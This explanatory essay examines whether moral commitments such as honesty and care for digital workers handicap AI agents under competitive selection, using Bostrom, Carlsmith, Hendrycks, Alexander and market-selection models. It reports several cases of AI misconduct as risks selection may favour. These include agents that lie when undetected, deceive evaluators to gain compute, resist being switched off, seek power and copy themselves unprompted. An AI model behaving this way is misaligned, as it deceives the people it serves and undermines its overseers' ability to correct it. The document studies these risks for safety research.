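# Costly moral commitments as a competitive handicap among AI agents

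## What a moral cost is, and what it means to be outcompeted

A costly moral commitment is a lasting disposition to spend resources or give up gains for something other than one's own future power. Agents with such commitments may lose ground to agents without them in business, war or any other contest where early gains make later growth possible. The philosopher Nick Bostrom raised this worry about digital minds in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), long before anyone could build a capable AI agent. The worry now extends to AI systems that could run companies, laboratories or armies with little human involvement.

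Two hypothetical firms, both run entirely by AI systems, sell the same accounting service. Each relies on several thousand AI workers whose experiences may or may not matter morally. One firm spends part of its surplus on the welfare of those workers. It also refuses to deceive customers, even when a misleading claim would win a contract and nobody would find out. Its rival does neither, and spends its whole surplus on more processors, more copies of its best workers and more advertising. All else being equal, the rival has more to invest every quarter, and it can overtake the first firm without bearing it any ill will.

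A moral commitment may earn back some or all of its cost. For example, customers might pay extra for honesty, and contented workers might do better work. Only the cost that remains after such returns is a competitive handicap.

### Three kinds of commitment

The honest firm's welfare budget is spending for the benefit of others. Its honesty is restraint, which forgoes nothing on most days but may forgo a great deal when a lie would be profitable. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) illustrates the disadvantage of restraint with two AI agents, one following the rule "never break the law" and the other "don't get caught breaking the law". The agent with the looser rule may seldom commit a crime, but it can do everything the stricter agent can do and more, so it has an advantage whenever an undetected crime would be profitable. The argument assumes that everyone else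 treats the two agents alike. If customers can tell which rule an agent follows, the agent with the looser rule may lose business.

An agent may also pursue some ends for their own sake. Bostrom's examples include humour, love, art, games, friendship and scientific discovery. He points out that evolution once favoured the dispositions behind these activities, but this doesn't guarantee that a future economy will. He calls agents that keep consciousness and activities of this sort "eudaemonic agents". Consciousness is a possible cost because an unconscious process might do the same work with less computing power.

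An agent can postpone some of these commitments more easily than others. It can delay spending a welfare budget for ten years, and the budget may grow in the meantime. But an agent that lies now and plans to be truthful once it is rich has given up its commitment to honesty for as long as it lies. Consciousness is even harder to postpone, because an agent that has removed its own capacity for experience may no longer want to restore it.

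### Labour, values and the things valued

In a July 2025 talk called *Can goodness compete?*, Joe Carlsmith, then a senior research analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, said that the problem would remain even if machines did all the work, and even if engineers could reliably make AI systems do what their designers intend. *Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria Workshop at ICML 2025* (Schaeffer, 2025) contains notes on the talk.

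Carlsmith distinguishes labour, the values that direct it, and the things valued. When parents hire a security guard to protect their children, the guard supplies the labour, the parents' care directs it, and the children are what the parents value. In ordinary employment, all three usually involve the same person, because most people work on behalf of their own values and partly for their own welfare. Carlsmith expects human labour to be wildly uncompetitive once technology is advanced enough, but human values could still direct the machines that replace it. Whether agents acting on humane values can compete is therefore a separate question from whether an economy needs human workers.

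The question about the two accounting firms still applies even though no human works in either. The honest firm relies on its digital workers for labour and also values them for their own sake. Its rival buys labour of the same quality but sees it only as a means to get work done.

Carlsmith admits that the separation is strange and open to challenge. An agent's aims may not separate neatly from its ways of working, and a system that learns from experience might come to want something different after years of doing nothing but making money. The separation is still useful because it isolates the cost of the values themselves.

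Much of the discussion of AI concerns a different cost, the "alignment tax." Alignment is the work of getting an AI system to pursue the aims its designers intend, and the tax is whatever competitive disadvantage comes with it. Schaeffer records two such taxes from Carlsmith's talk. The first falls on development and deployment, because an aligned system may be slower to build or more expensive to run. The second comes from the content of the system's values, for instance from deontological constraints, which are rules that forbid an act whatever the gain. If engineers eliminated the first tax, the honest firm's managing AI would be as cheap and as capable as its rival's, but it would still turn down the profitable lie, and better alignment work would make that refusal more dependable.

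### How selection reaches AI agents

A cost matters in the long run only if some process turns it into a competitive loss. In biology that process is natural selection, which Hendrycks argues can also operate outside biology. He relies on three conditions from the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin: individuals vary, later versions resemble earlier ones, and different variants spread at different rates. None of these requires genes or births. The philosopher Maarten Boudry rejects the alarming conclusions others draw, but he agrees in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) that selection works in software as well as in living tissue.

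Hendrycks also appeals to the Price equation, the standard formula for how the average of a trait changes in a population:

w̄ Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

Let z be the fraction of its surplus that a firm spends on welfare, and w the factor by which the firm grows in one period. A bar marks an average across all firms, weighted by size, and Δ marks the change over the period. The covariance term is negative when firms that give more grow less. The last term is negative when firms cut their own giving during the period. Average giving can thus fall because generous firms shrink relative to others, or because they keep their relative size but become less generous.

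Among AI agents the channels are mostly ordinary business decisions:

- Copying is the most direct. An operator who finds one agent more profitable than another can run more copies of it at once. Bostrom notes that digital minds need no childhood, and that their population could double in days or less.
- Retraining carries traits from one version to the next. Developers customise an existing system, or train a new one from scratch with the data, architecture and training environment that worked before, and Hendrycks counts this reuse as inheritance too.
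- Purchase decides which products their makers go on improving and which ones competitors imitate. Hendrycks's example is the web browser: Microsoft gave up Internet Explorer and built its successor, Edge, on the same underlying technology as Google's Chrome.
- Investment and reinvested profit enlarge whatever already earns well. An outside investor may move capital to the better-performing firm, but the rival accounting firm needs no investor to expand. It can buy processors out of its own earnings.

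Bostrom defines reproductive success broadly enough to cover all of this, including the spread of forms of organisation. If a third firm copies the rival's misleading sales script, the script has reproduced, even if the firm that wrote it fails.

Which traits selection favours depends on who or what does the selecting. In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish "breeder" scenarios, where humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises from the open environment. In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich compare AI development to animal domestication. They argue that people with foresight choose which systems to keep, and may well choose docile and obedient ones even in a ruthless market. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answer that breeders can go wrong too, because evaluators can judge a complex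 system only by its outward behaviour, which limits their ability to test for rare catastrophic failures. They also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without being explicitly prompted to. They concede that evolution did not produce this behaviour, but think it could open the way to the ecosystem scenario.

The accounting market has features of both the breeder and ecosystem categories. Customers act as breeders, but they can select only on what they see. Honesty may bring in business when customers can detect lies, but otherwise they may reward the better liar while believing that they have picked the more honest firm. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, object that the two categories will be hard to use in regulation until someone turns them into measurable thresholds. Without such thresholds, it is also hard to predict which category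 a particular market will resemble.

### Extinction and a shrinking share

Bostrom distinguishes two senses in which a type of agent can be outcompeted. In the familiar sense, it goes extinct because its rivals gradually acquire its resources until it has nothing left to live on. In the other sense, it survives, perhaps in undiminished numbers, but its share of all resources keeps falling. The honest firm, for example, might keep its workers and its welfare budget forever while the economy around it grows a millionfold.

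Bostrom doubts that the stronger agents would leave such a firm in peace. Even if they did, he would consider the outcome a disaster, because they would use space, sunlight and matter for nothing worthwhile when eudaemonic agents could have used them well. Strict property rights would protect only what the eudaemonic agents already owned. The eudaemonic agents might also win some new territory, but the more efficient agents would eventually reach the rest first.

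That judgement depends mainly on the lost opportunity, which a falling share measures only roughly. Bostrom allows that non-eudaemonic agents could do good on balance while reducing the eudaemonic share, provided they add enough to the total. If committed agents go from holding half of an economy of 100 units to one per cent of an economy of 20,000, their holdings rise from 50 units to 200. They have lost something only compared with what they could otherwise have had. The judgement also assumes that more resources in good hands keep producing more value. Someone who cares mostly that a decent society exists somewhere, and much less about its size, will find a shrinking share easier to accept than Bostrom does.

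An agent can also survive but lose its moral commitment. Bostrom mentions eudaemonic agents that remain competitive only by giving up their eudaemonic inclinations or permanently suppressing them. If the honest firm cancels its welfare budget under pressure and prospers, a count of surviving firms will still include it, even though its commitment is gone. The last term of the Price equation measures this change.

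### Wasteful conflict and inherent disadvantage

Competition can damage good values even when it doesn't put them at a particular disadvantage. Negative-sum competition leaves every participant worse off than an available agreement would. In the standard example, an arms race, two states each build weapons because the other does, though both would prefer to have smaller arsenals and spend the savings elsewhere. The remedy is an agreement that each side can trust the other to keep. Both sides want one, but such agreements are hard to reach.

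An inherent disadvantage is a handicap that comes from the content of an agent's values and would remain even without wasteful conflict. Carlsmith's main example is a race to settle the universe. Suppose burning up a whole galaxy lets a settler travel one per cent faster towards the next. An agent that cares only about expansion will always make this trade, while one that wants to use the galaxy for anything else will refuse. Carlsmith leaves open whether the physics of space travel would create such a trade-off.

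The expanding agent in this example is a pure maximizer, which puts everything it has into increasing its resources and has no other use for them. Carlsmith called such agents "locusts" but came to regret the label because it suggests vermin. They differ from the paperclip maximizer, the stock example of an AI with a worthless goal. A paperclip maximizer gathers resources to turn them into paperclips, so it too loses when galaxies burn, and it has reason to join an agreement against burning them. Until it uses its resources, it can behave just as a benevolent agent would. The strategy-stealing assumption, which claims that agents with good values can copy any rival's way of gaining influence, rests on this similarity. A rival with pointless or even repugnant aims may therefore be easier to live with than one that has no aim beyond growth.

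Carlsmith complains that *Meditations on Moloch*, Scott Alexander's influential essay on competition and the loss of values, does not adequately separate negative-sum competition from inherent disadvantage. Millidge, in *Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, calls the essay foundational for his own thinking about many competing agents. The distinction matters because the two problems have different remedies. In negative-sum competition such as an arms race, everyone gains from a good treaty. A pure maximizer might sign one too, if war would destroy more of its resources than it could hope to win, but it would not agree to grow more slowly so that others could enjoy what they have. The remaining remedy for inherent disadvantage is to prevent such agents from arising or growing powerful, and Carlsmith finds the degree of control this would require frightening in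 its own right.

Whether a trait is an inherent disadvantage also depends on the rival. Honesty is a handicap only when the rival is willing to lie. Carlsmith concedes that his argument lets him choose a rival with any possible values. Even if some conceivable agent would outgrow a moral one, it doesn't follow that anyone will build that agent or that selection will produce it.

A rival can also compete like a pure maximizer for a long time without being one. If the owner of the second accounting firm plans to endow a hospital in fifty years but reinvests all the profits until then, the firm's accounts will look the same as they would under an owner who reinvests only for the sake of growth.

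## How a small cost turns into a loss of share

Suppose the two accounting firms start with equal capital and earn the same return on it, g per year. The rival reinvests everything, so its capital M grows at the rate g. The honest firm spends a fraction c of its surplus on its workers' welfare, so its capital G grows at the rate g(1 − c). That fraction is its handicap. Dividing one firm's capital by the other's gives

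G(t)/M(t) = G(0)/M(0) × exp(−cgt)

The growth the firms have in common cancels out, leaving only the difference between their rates, cg. With a return of 5 per cent a year and a handicap of 10 per cent, the difference is half a percentage point a year. After fifty years the honest firm still holds about 44 per cent of the combined capital.

Fifty years is a short time at that growth rate, because the rival's capital doubles only about every 14 years. If n is the number of times the rival's capital has doubled, exp(−cgt) equals 2^(−cn), so the loss depends on the number of doublings, not the number of years. The ratio of moral to maximizer resources halves every 1/c doublings, which is every ten doublings for a 10 per cent handicap and every hundred for a 1 per cent handicap. Ten doublings take about 230 years in an economy that grows by 3 per cent a year, and ten years in one that doubles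 annually. For this reason, Bostrom warns that the "long run" of evolutionary argument may be quite short for digital minds.

### Forty-four doublings

Energy gives a rough idea of how many doublings could lie ahead. The figures that follow are the author's arithmetic. Humanity now uses power at a rate of about 2 × 10^13 watts, and the Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10^26 watts. The second figure is 19 trillion times the first, or about 44 doublings. If moral agents and pure maximizers begin with equal shares, this is how they stand after the maximizers have doubled 44 times:

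| Handicap | Final moral share | Growth of moral agents' own resources |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 42% | 13 trillion-fold |
| 5% | 18% | 3.8 trillion-fold |
| 10% | 4.5% | 830 billion-fold |
| 20% | 0.2% | 39 billion-fold |

A handicap of 1 per cent barely reduces the moral side's share, even over an expansion this large, while a handicap of 10 per cent removes most of it. Showing that morality is a handicap is therefore not enough to predict the outcome without knowing how large the handicap is.

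The moral agents still become vastly richer in every row. This growth stops once the Sun's whole output has an owner, because one side can then gain only what the other loses. If property is secure, the moral side keeps its 4.5 per cent share for good. If the two sides continue to fight over resources, and the maximizers' advantage carries over into that fight, the ratio keeps halving and the moral side's holdings also shrink in absolute terms.

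Expansion to other stars would postpone that moment but slow the growth. Bostrom notes that even if colonisation proceeds at the speed of light, resources grow only as a power of time, while a population of copies can grow exponentially. The volume of a sphere that expands at constant speed grows with the cube of time, so each tenfold increase in elapsed time brings about ten doublings. A 10 per cent handicap would then halve the ratio from year 1,000 to year 10,000, and would take until year 100,000 to halve it again.

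All this assumes that the cost stays proportional to growth. Suppose instead that the honest firm spends a fixed sum F every year, however rich it becomes. Its capital then follows

G(t) = (G(0) − F/g) exp(gt) + F/g

A firm that spends a fixed amount F each year and earns a return g on its capital ends up with almost exactly the capital it would have had if it had given away F/g on the first day and reinvested everything since. With capital of 100 million, a return of 5 per cent and a fixed budget of 1 million a year, the equivalent gift is 20 million, and the firm's capital settles at 0.8 of its rival's. A promise to preserve one planet is a fixed cost of this kind, but a promise to spend a tenth of all income on others is not, because the amount spent grows with income.

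In some other cases, a moral commitment need not reduce an agent's share. An agent that postpones its spending has no handicap until it starts to spend. A tax on maximizers could cancel the handicap, and agents with a comfortable surplus may survive despite it.

### New moral agents

So far nobody has changed sides. But the owner of a ruthless firm might develop a conscience, or leave the firm to an heir who has one. Let p be the moral share, s the rate at which selection removes it (s = cg in the model above), and m the fraction of the maximizers' resources that passes into moral hands each year. Then

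dp/dt = m(1 − p) − sp(1 − p) = (1 − p)(m − sp)

The first term is the inflow of converts from the maximizers, who hold the remaining 1 − p, and the second is the loss to selection. If m is smaller than s, the two balance when p = m/s. If m is larger, converts arrive faster than selection can remove them, and the moral share climbs towards 100 per cent.

If s is 0.5 per cent a year, the figure for the two accounting firms, and m is 0.1 per cent, the moral share settles at 20 per cent, whether it starts at 90 per cent or 1 per cent. It gets there slowly. Near 20 per cent, the remaining gap halves about every 170 years. Biologists use the same reasoning to explain why harmful mutations persist in a population even though selection constantly removes them.

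With a small but steady flow of converts, moral agents thus become a permanent minority in the long run instead of dying out. The size of that minority depends on m, and there is reason to expect m to be small among advanced agents. A pure maximizer that can foresee its own conversion will try to prevent it, since a moral successor would grow more slowly. Bostrom expects error-correcting codes and repeated checks to make copying almost perfectly reliable. He suggests that eudaemonic agents could use them to avoid producing maximizers by accident, but maximizers could use the same methods to avoid producing moral agents. If m fell to 0.01 per cent, the moral share would settle at 2 per cent. However, Bostrom doubts that anyone could fully control how growth, learning and enhancement change an agent's character.

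Moral agents can also become maximizers. If a fraction u of moral resources passes to maximizers each year and nothing comes back, the moral share goes to zero even without a competitive handicap. With flows of 0.1 per cent in both directions and s still at 0.5 per cent, the moral share settles at about 16 per cent, compared with 20 per cent when resources flow only from maximizers to moral agents.

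According to Bostrom, preserving the initial eudaemonic population's values requires a return flow at least as large as any such leakage. If the moral side also has a handicap, the return flow must make up for selection too. To hold half of all resources against a leakage of 0.1 per cent, the moral side would need to win back 0.35 per cent of the maximizers' resources every year. One way he suggests to reduce the leakage is a "safety pact", in which an agent gives trusted others the power to reverse changes to its character that its earlier self would have rejected.

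### Which traders survive

The model above fixes each side's spending in advance. Economists have studied a richer case in which traders decide how much to save and which future events to bet on. The market selection hypothesis is the conjecture that wealth then flows from other traders to rational ones. *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (Blume and Easley, 2008) describes how Milton Friedman and other economists used an early version of it to defend the assumption that firms maximize profit.

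Blume and Easley's first result, from 1992, concerns traders who follow set rules for saving and betting. When all of them save at the same rate, those who maximize the expected logarithm of their wealth in the next period end up with all the wealth. The logarithm matters because gains and losses multiply over time. A trader who stakes everything on the likeliest event may earn a higher average return, but is ruined the first time that event doesn't happen. To survive, a pure maximizer must therefore be more cautious than one that simply maximizes its expected resources. The 1992 work also shows that success need not reflect good judgement. If nobody follows the logarithmic rule, the most accurate forecaster need not win, and a rational trader can lose out to an irrational one whose wealth grows faster.

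Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, let traders choose how much to save and gave them all the same discount factor, which is the weight a trader puts on consumption one period ahead relative to consumption now. In this setting, the accurate forecasters drive the inaccurate ones out of the market.

Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, extended the result to every allocation that is Pareto optimal, meaning that nobody could be better off without making someone else worse off. In such an allocation, discount factors and beliefs alone determine who survives. In the simplest version, where chance events are independent and their probabilities never change, each trader has a survival index:

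survival index = log(discount factor) − Σ p log(p/q)

Here p is the true probability of an event, q is the probability the trader assigns to it, and the sum runs over all possible events. The sum is zero for a trader whose beliefs are correct and grows as those beliefs become less accurate. Any trader whose index is below the highest in the market eventually consumes almost nothing.

More accurate beliefs can compensate for higher spending. If traders bet on a fair coin and one of them wrongly believes that it lands heads 60 per cent of the time, the mistake lowers that trader's index by about 0.02 per period, by the author's arithmetic. With a discount factor of 0.99, the mistaken trader will lose to a well-informed trader with a factor of 0.98 but defeat one with a factor of 0.96. The break-even point is about 0.97. When utility is logarithmic, the discount factor is also the fraction of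 wealth that a trader saves each period, so the well-informed trader can spend 3 per cent of its wealth each period and still keep level with a mistaken rival that spends 1 per cent.

Under these theorems, a moral agent falls behind only if it spends sooner or more freely than its competitors, or if its morals distort its view of the facts. The models count any spending that brings no return as consumption, whether it goes to workers' welfare or to yachts, and what a trader chooses to consume doesn't affect whether it survives. Two traders with the same patience and equally correct beliefs will both last, even if one spends on charity and the other on luxuries. The theorems don't quite cover a pure maximizer, because every trader in the models eventually wants to consume something. A pure maximizer resembles the limiting case of a trader with a discount factor of one.

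A disadvantage can eliminate an agent's share even if it fades over time. In their 2008 survey, Blume and Easley consider traders who all eventually learn the truth, though some begin with more unknown quantities to estimate. The slower learners' share falls toward zero even as their forecasts improve, because their disadvantage shrinks each period but its running total grows without limit. In the earlier example of a fixed welfare budget, the running total stays finite, so the honest firm keeps a stable share.

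### What the market results assume

The first assumption is that markets are complete, so that traders can buy or sell a claim on every possible future event. Without such claims, a well-informed trader may have no way to profit from what it knows. Blume and Easley give an example of an asset that doubles in value each period. One trader knows this, while another believes that the asset triples. The optimist saves more because of its mistake, and the informed trader cannot bet against it. They start with equal wealth, but after ten periods the informed trader has less than 2 per cent of the total.

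Blume and Easley concede that their example is contrived. The economist Tarek Coury and a co-author reach the more general conclusion that incomplete markets select for a range of beliefs, at least some of which never converge on the truth, whatever the traders' discount factors. An honest firm that foresees a rival's disgrace is in a similar position if no market lets it bet on the scandal, because it gains nothing from its foresight until the scandal breaks and may close before then.

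The results also require a limit on total resources. Blume and Easley (2010), in *Heterogeneity, Selection, and Wealth Dynamics*, list rapid growth in consumption among the conditions under which market selection can fail. When the economy grows fast enough, the content of an agent's values does affect its survival, and agents whose wants are easily satisfied are at a disadvantage. Such an agent gains little from more wealth, so it has less reason to save and spends more while it is still relatively poor. An economy growing through 44 doublings is more like this case than the bounded one, at least until it approaches the limit.

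Finally, each trader lives forever with the same preferences, and nobody copies successful traders. Blume and Easley leave out such social learning deliberately, partly because trading in developed financial markets may move wealth much faster than traders learn from one another. This simplification is reasonable for a stock exchange but fits AI agents less well, since their operators can retrain or replace them at short notice. The flows m and u are both zero in the market models, so the theorems don't show how large a moral minority would persist if agents' commitments could change.

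### Theft, threats, alliances and cycles

A model of growth rates also leaves out most of what agents do to each other. Theft is the easiest of these to add, because it has the same effect on the moral share as moral agents turning into maximizers. Bostrom's idea of theft includes coups, small assaults, and pressure on governments to pass unfair laws. He allows that eudaemonic agents could steal too, but expects them to lose more than they take because they are less productive. That follows only if productive agents are also good at taking and defending property. A less productive agent in a better defensive position could keep what it has.

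Threats may put a moral agent at a further disadvantage. The honest firm might pay a blackmailer to leave its digital workers unharmed. A pure maximizer would pay only to protect its resources, so blackmailers have fewer ways to pressure it. An agent's share is a poor guide to how vulnerable it is to such pressure or how well it can apply it. A small agent that can destroy far more than it owns may extract concessions from much larger ones.

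Alliances could help the moral side. Bostrom sees no reason why a war over resources should set all eudaemonic agents against all the others. If two coalitions of maximizers each held 45 per cent of resources, both would want the support of the moral agents who held the remaining 10 per cent. Advanced agents might also be able to prove that they have bound themselves permanently to one side, perhaps by letting others inspect their minds. Moral agents who joined the winning coalition on good terms could then be permanently secure, even though they grow more slowly than their allies. This works only if the maximizers need their help before the contest is decided and nobody can undo the commitment afterwards.

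The handicap is also fixed in the model, but it may depend on who else is in the market. Blume and Easley (2007), in *Market Competition and Selection*, report such an effect among firms that grow by reinvesting their earnings. Prices change as capital moves between firms, and this alters which firms are most profitable. The process therefore need not settle down, and inefficient firms can drive out efficient ones.

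In some contests A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so no competitor is strongest overall. Suppose that some accounting firms trust their suppliers, some audit them, and some cheat. Cheats prosper among trusting firms, but then lose business to auditing firms, which they cannot fool. Once the cheats are gone, trusting firms overtake auditing firms because they don't pay for audits, and cheats can prosper again. The combined share of the two honest kinds of firm may rise and fall indefinitely, even though honesty is a handicap at one stage of every cycle.

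## The case that competition removes moral commitments

The claim that competition will strip AI agents of their moral commitments needs five premises:

1. Agents differ in their commitments, and at least a few have none.
2. Agents pass these differences on to their copies, successors or imitators.
3. A commitment makes its holder grow more slowly than it otherwise would.
4. No authority above the competitors stops selection or changes what it rewards.
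5. Competition lasts long enough for the difference in growth to add up.

If all five premises hold, committed agents' share of resources falls towards zero, even if no competitor sets out to harm them. Bostrom argues for the first and fourth, and treats the third as a supposition worth taking seriously. Alexander, in *Meditations on Moloch*, argues mainly for the third and fourth. Hendrycks applies the first three to AI systems and gives the most direct defence of the fifth, which is that AI generations could be very short.

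### Bostrom's two scenarios

In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom disputes what he calls the Panglossian view, the belief that evolution's past record gives good grounds to expect further improvement. That record may owe a lot to luck. If life died out on 99.9 per cent of planets before anyone there could think about evolution, the surviving observers would still look back on a history of success. Even if past progress was nearly inevitable, conditions may change. Bostrom describes two scenarios in which evolution keeps producing more complex and intelligent things while everything of value disappears. He offers them as possibilities and says there is no strong reason for or against treating them as the default course.

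In the first scenario, called "the mindless outsourcers," people copy their minds into computers, and these uploads can make further copies of themselves. Researchers then learn to separate a mind into modules and to connect modules from different minds. An upload that needs its accounts done can rent an arithmetic module. Later it can rent a language module, and eventually an executive module that examines its goals and runs its affairs. Uploads that insist on doing these things themselves may enjoy it, but they work less efficiently and fall behind their competitors. The economy may eventually consist of modules working for one another, with no conscious being among them.

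Whether outsourcing goes that far depends on how closely the modules must be matched to one another. A mathematics module may work well only with a language module built to match it, and both may need a matching executive module. The most efficient unit might then be about the size of a human mind, and selection would not break it into parts. Bostrom accepts this possibility but sees no good reason to rely on it, since human minds may be efficient only within the limits of biological neurons.

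In the second scenario, all work and no fun, the workers may remain conscious, but they spend their lives on dull, repetitive tasks. Humour, friendship and play have disappeared because they no longer help anyone to multiply. Bostrom takes this seriously partly because present-day humans are far from maximizing their reproduction. A man who wanted as many descendants as possible would donate to sperm banks at every opportunity, but hardly any men do. Human tastes evolved under earlier conditions and have not adapted to present ones. Slow reproduction also lets the economy grow faster than the population, which leaves people with income to spend on things other than survival.

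Uploads would remove that protection because their numbers could grow faster than any economy. A welfare scheme that guaranteed every copy an income would soon go bankrupt, and average income would fall until few uploads could afford to copy themselves. At that level, an upload that spends an hour on music loses an hour it needed to support itself. The third premise is then hard to reject, unless the music makes the upload more productive or serves as a costly signal of its quality, which Bostrom doubts.

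Both scenarios can happen even if most agents aren't maximizers. Bostrom assumes that some people alive today would gladly upload, copy themselves and give up leisure if this increased their numbers. As long as a few such people exist, restraint by everyone else doesn't help, because they multiply fastest. He sees no way to remove them from the population that is both practical and ethical.

The smaller the moral majority's handicap, the larger the minority of maximizers must be to overtake it. If maximizers start with one millionth of all resources and the economy grows until it uses the Sun's whole output, then by the author's arithmetic their final share is about 0.003 per cent with a 10 per cent handicap, about 30 per cent with a 30 per cent handicap, and over 99.9 per cent with a 50 per cent handicap. A tiny minority is therefore enough only if moral commitments impose a very large handicap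 or the contest continues long after the economy reaches that limit. Outsourcing whole minds might give maximizers an advantage of that size, but cutting a modest budget for workers' welfare would not.

### Why free exchange may not protect eudaemonic agents

Bostrom considers the economic objection that people who value eudaemonic life can pay for it themselves, and that nobody thinks governments must tax investment to protect ordinary consumption. On this view, a free market might strike the right balance between investing in soulless but productive machines and spending the proceeds on a good life. He gives three reasons to doubt this.

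First, property rights may be imperfect, which exposes eudaemonic agents to theft and leaves unclaimed territory to whoever arrives first. Second, values drift, so eudaemonic agents can lose resources through the leakage described earlier even if every contract is fair.

The third reason is the free-rider problem, which arises when people can enjoy a benefit whether or not they help pay for it. Suppose a million people would each pay up to $1,000 to ensure that eudaemonic agents still exist in the distant future, and a fund of $100 million would achieve this. The project is worth ten times its cost. But someone who contributes a fair share of $100 supplies only a millionth of the money and gets back a benefit worth a tenth of a cent, so everyone waits for others to contribute and the fund raises nothing.

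The free-rider problem doesn't affect all moral agents equally. A donor who counts everyone's benefit, not just their own, values the same $100 contribution at $1,000 and will pay. A single agent that owned a large part of the economy might find it worthwhile to pay for the whole fund itself. The problem is worst when many small agents each care a little about the future of eudaemonic life, and mostly for their own satisfaction.

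Bostrom returned to these scenarios in chapter 11 of his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The chapter considers a "multipolar" world, in which many powerful machine intelligences exist and none has taken control. According to *Superintelligence 18*, a reading group's summary of part of the chapter, biological humans might lead poor and meagre lives in such a world. The machines' welfare might matter more, because humans would be relatively few. The machines might live much like slaves, and selection might favour those that like it. The workers in the second scenario may then be content, because they enjoy endless labour, even though they have no friendships, games or art.

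The chapter returns to the unconscious outsourcers, and Bostrom compares a world of technical marvels without conscious minds to a Disneyland without children. Alexander's *Growing Children For Bostrom's Disneyland* (2014) describes this multipolar world as having billions or trillions of agents, probably digital and each roughly equal to a human, in brutal Malthusian competition. In Malthusian competition, the population grows until most of its members have barely enough to survive.

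### Alexander's trap

In *Meditations on Moloch*, also from 2014, Alexander uses the ancient god of child sacrifice as an image for a system that harms everyone in it although nobody wants it to. He draws a general pattern from fourteen examples, from arms races to cancer. Several competitors are trying to get as much of some good as they can, and a chance arises to get more of it by sacrificing another value. Those who take the chance prosper, and those who refuse die out. Once all the remaining competitors have made the sacrifice, their relative positions are about the same as before, but the sacrificed value is gone. The process repeats until they have nothing left to sacrifice.

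His clearest case is an island where a few rats arrive and find plenty to eat, which leaves them time to make art. Each has a dozen children, and within a few generations the island holds 10,000 rats, as many as it can feed. From then on, some of each generation must die. One sect gives up art to spend more time looking for food, and slightly fewer of its members starve. After a while no rat makes art, and any sect that tries to revive it soon disappears. Rats that choose to have small families also disappear.

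How fast foragers replace artists depends on how much making art reduces the number of young that survive. If foragers start as 1 per cent of the population and leave 5 per cent more surviving young than artists do, they will make up half of it after about 94 generations. After about 280, fewer than one rat in 10,000 will be an artist. Artists can multiply too while the island is still filling up. Their art causes them to die out only once the island is full and each additional forager takes an artist's place.

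The story contains both of the problems that Carlsmith separates. Alexander's rats also eat the island's nuts so fast that the nuts run out and most of the rats die. All the sects would gain from an enforceable limit on how many nuts each rat eats. The loss of art is harder to remedy. A forager that misses painting would welcome a rule that gave everyone an hour a day for it, but a forager with no interest in art would give up its advantage and get nothing back. Many of the essay's other examples involve reluctant competitors, such as a factory owner who would like to pay his workers better but can't while his rivals undercut him. A binding agreement among the owners could let him raise wages.

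Alexander expects technology to make the trap worse. Each invention gives competitors something new to trade away and weakens the restraints that now limit the trap, such as physical limits and spare resources. For example, a coffee plantation in Ethiopia has to offer tolerable wages and conditions to attract workers. Once a robot can pick the beans more cheaply, the owner no longer has to offer workers anything. The owner may have treated workers decently only because it was good business, with no moral commitment to lose. But an owner who did care about the workers would now have to pay extra to keep treating them well.

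Copying removes another restraint, children's ability to reject what their parents believe. Quiverfull is a Christian movement that encourages very large families. Its supporters calculate that if they start as 2 per cent of the population and have eight children per family while everyone else has two, they will make up half the population within three generations. However, as Alexander notes, they admit in their own article that 80 per cent of very religious children leave the church as adults. At that rate, eight children yield only 1.6 members to replace two parents, and the movement shrinks by a fifth each generation. An exact digital copy starts with all the original's convictions, so the second premise is much more secure for AI agents than for people.

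### Hendrycks on AI agents

Hendrycks starts with a company that has an AI system write advertisements from detailed instructions and has employees check the results. After a year without mistakes, managers drop the checks to save money and ask for a new campaign based on past successes. To let the system carry out open-ended tasks like this, they give it access to bank accounts, control over other AI systems, and the power to hire and fire. Companies that refuse to delegate lose to those that delegate. Human oversight therefore weakens just as selection among the agents begins to matter.

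Hendrycks supports the first premise by arguing that armies, companies and private individuals want different agents, and that less responsible owners will give theirs weaker constraints. He also expects a varied group of agents to make better decisions than a uniform one. For the fifth premise, he counts time in generations instead of years. If AI systems can edit and copy their own code, several generations could pass within minutes, and millions or billions within a human lifetime.

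An agent's share of resources changes only as fast as resources grow or change hands, so short generations alone do not make selection fast. An agent can rewrite its code a thousand times in an hour without anyone gaining or losing a processor. Buying land and building power stations may take years, even if the buyers think very quickly.

Hendrycks expects selection to favour agents that are useful, but also agents that appear useful, are hard to switch off, or seek power. He calls such behaviour selfish because it spreads the agent's own traits at others' expense. Selfishness in this sense requires neither malice nor awareness. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on his argument, adds the example of AI managers that lay off thousands of workers and may not believe they have done anything wrong.

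Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, supports the worry about appearances with a model in which people decide how much computing power goes to the successors of each AI system. If deceiving the human evaluators gets a system more computing power than its real ability alone would, selection favours both ability and deception. Honesty is then a handicap, even though the evaluators want it. Harris suggests that people could reduce the risk by allocating computing power according to objective tests rather than their own judgement.

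Hendrycks points to the history of AI as evidence that competition already erodes desirable traits. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that its makers could inspect. Later deep-learning systems can do far more, but even their developers understand them poorly. Hendrycks argues that developers gave up transparency because they were competing on performance. This shows that developers can give up a safety property when it conflicts with capability. It is weaker evidence about moral commitments, because Deep Blue had no moral commitments and differed from its successors in almost every other way too.

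He also asks whether the mechanisms that produce altruism in nature could make AI agents kind to humans:

- Reciprocity works between parties that have something to offer each other. People often cooperate with other people but rarely with ravens, and advanced AI agents may find humans equally unhelpful as partners.
- Kin selection favours help for relatives, and an AI agent's nearest relatives are other AIs.
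- Competition between groups encourages loyalty inside a group, often together with hostility towards outsiders.
- Moral reasoning would protect humans only if moral truths exist, if acting on them is good for humans, and if AI agents do act on them. Hendrycks thinks it would be foolish to stake humanity's future on all three.

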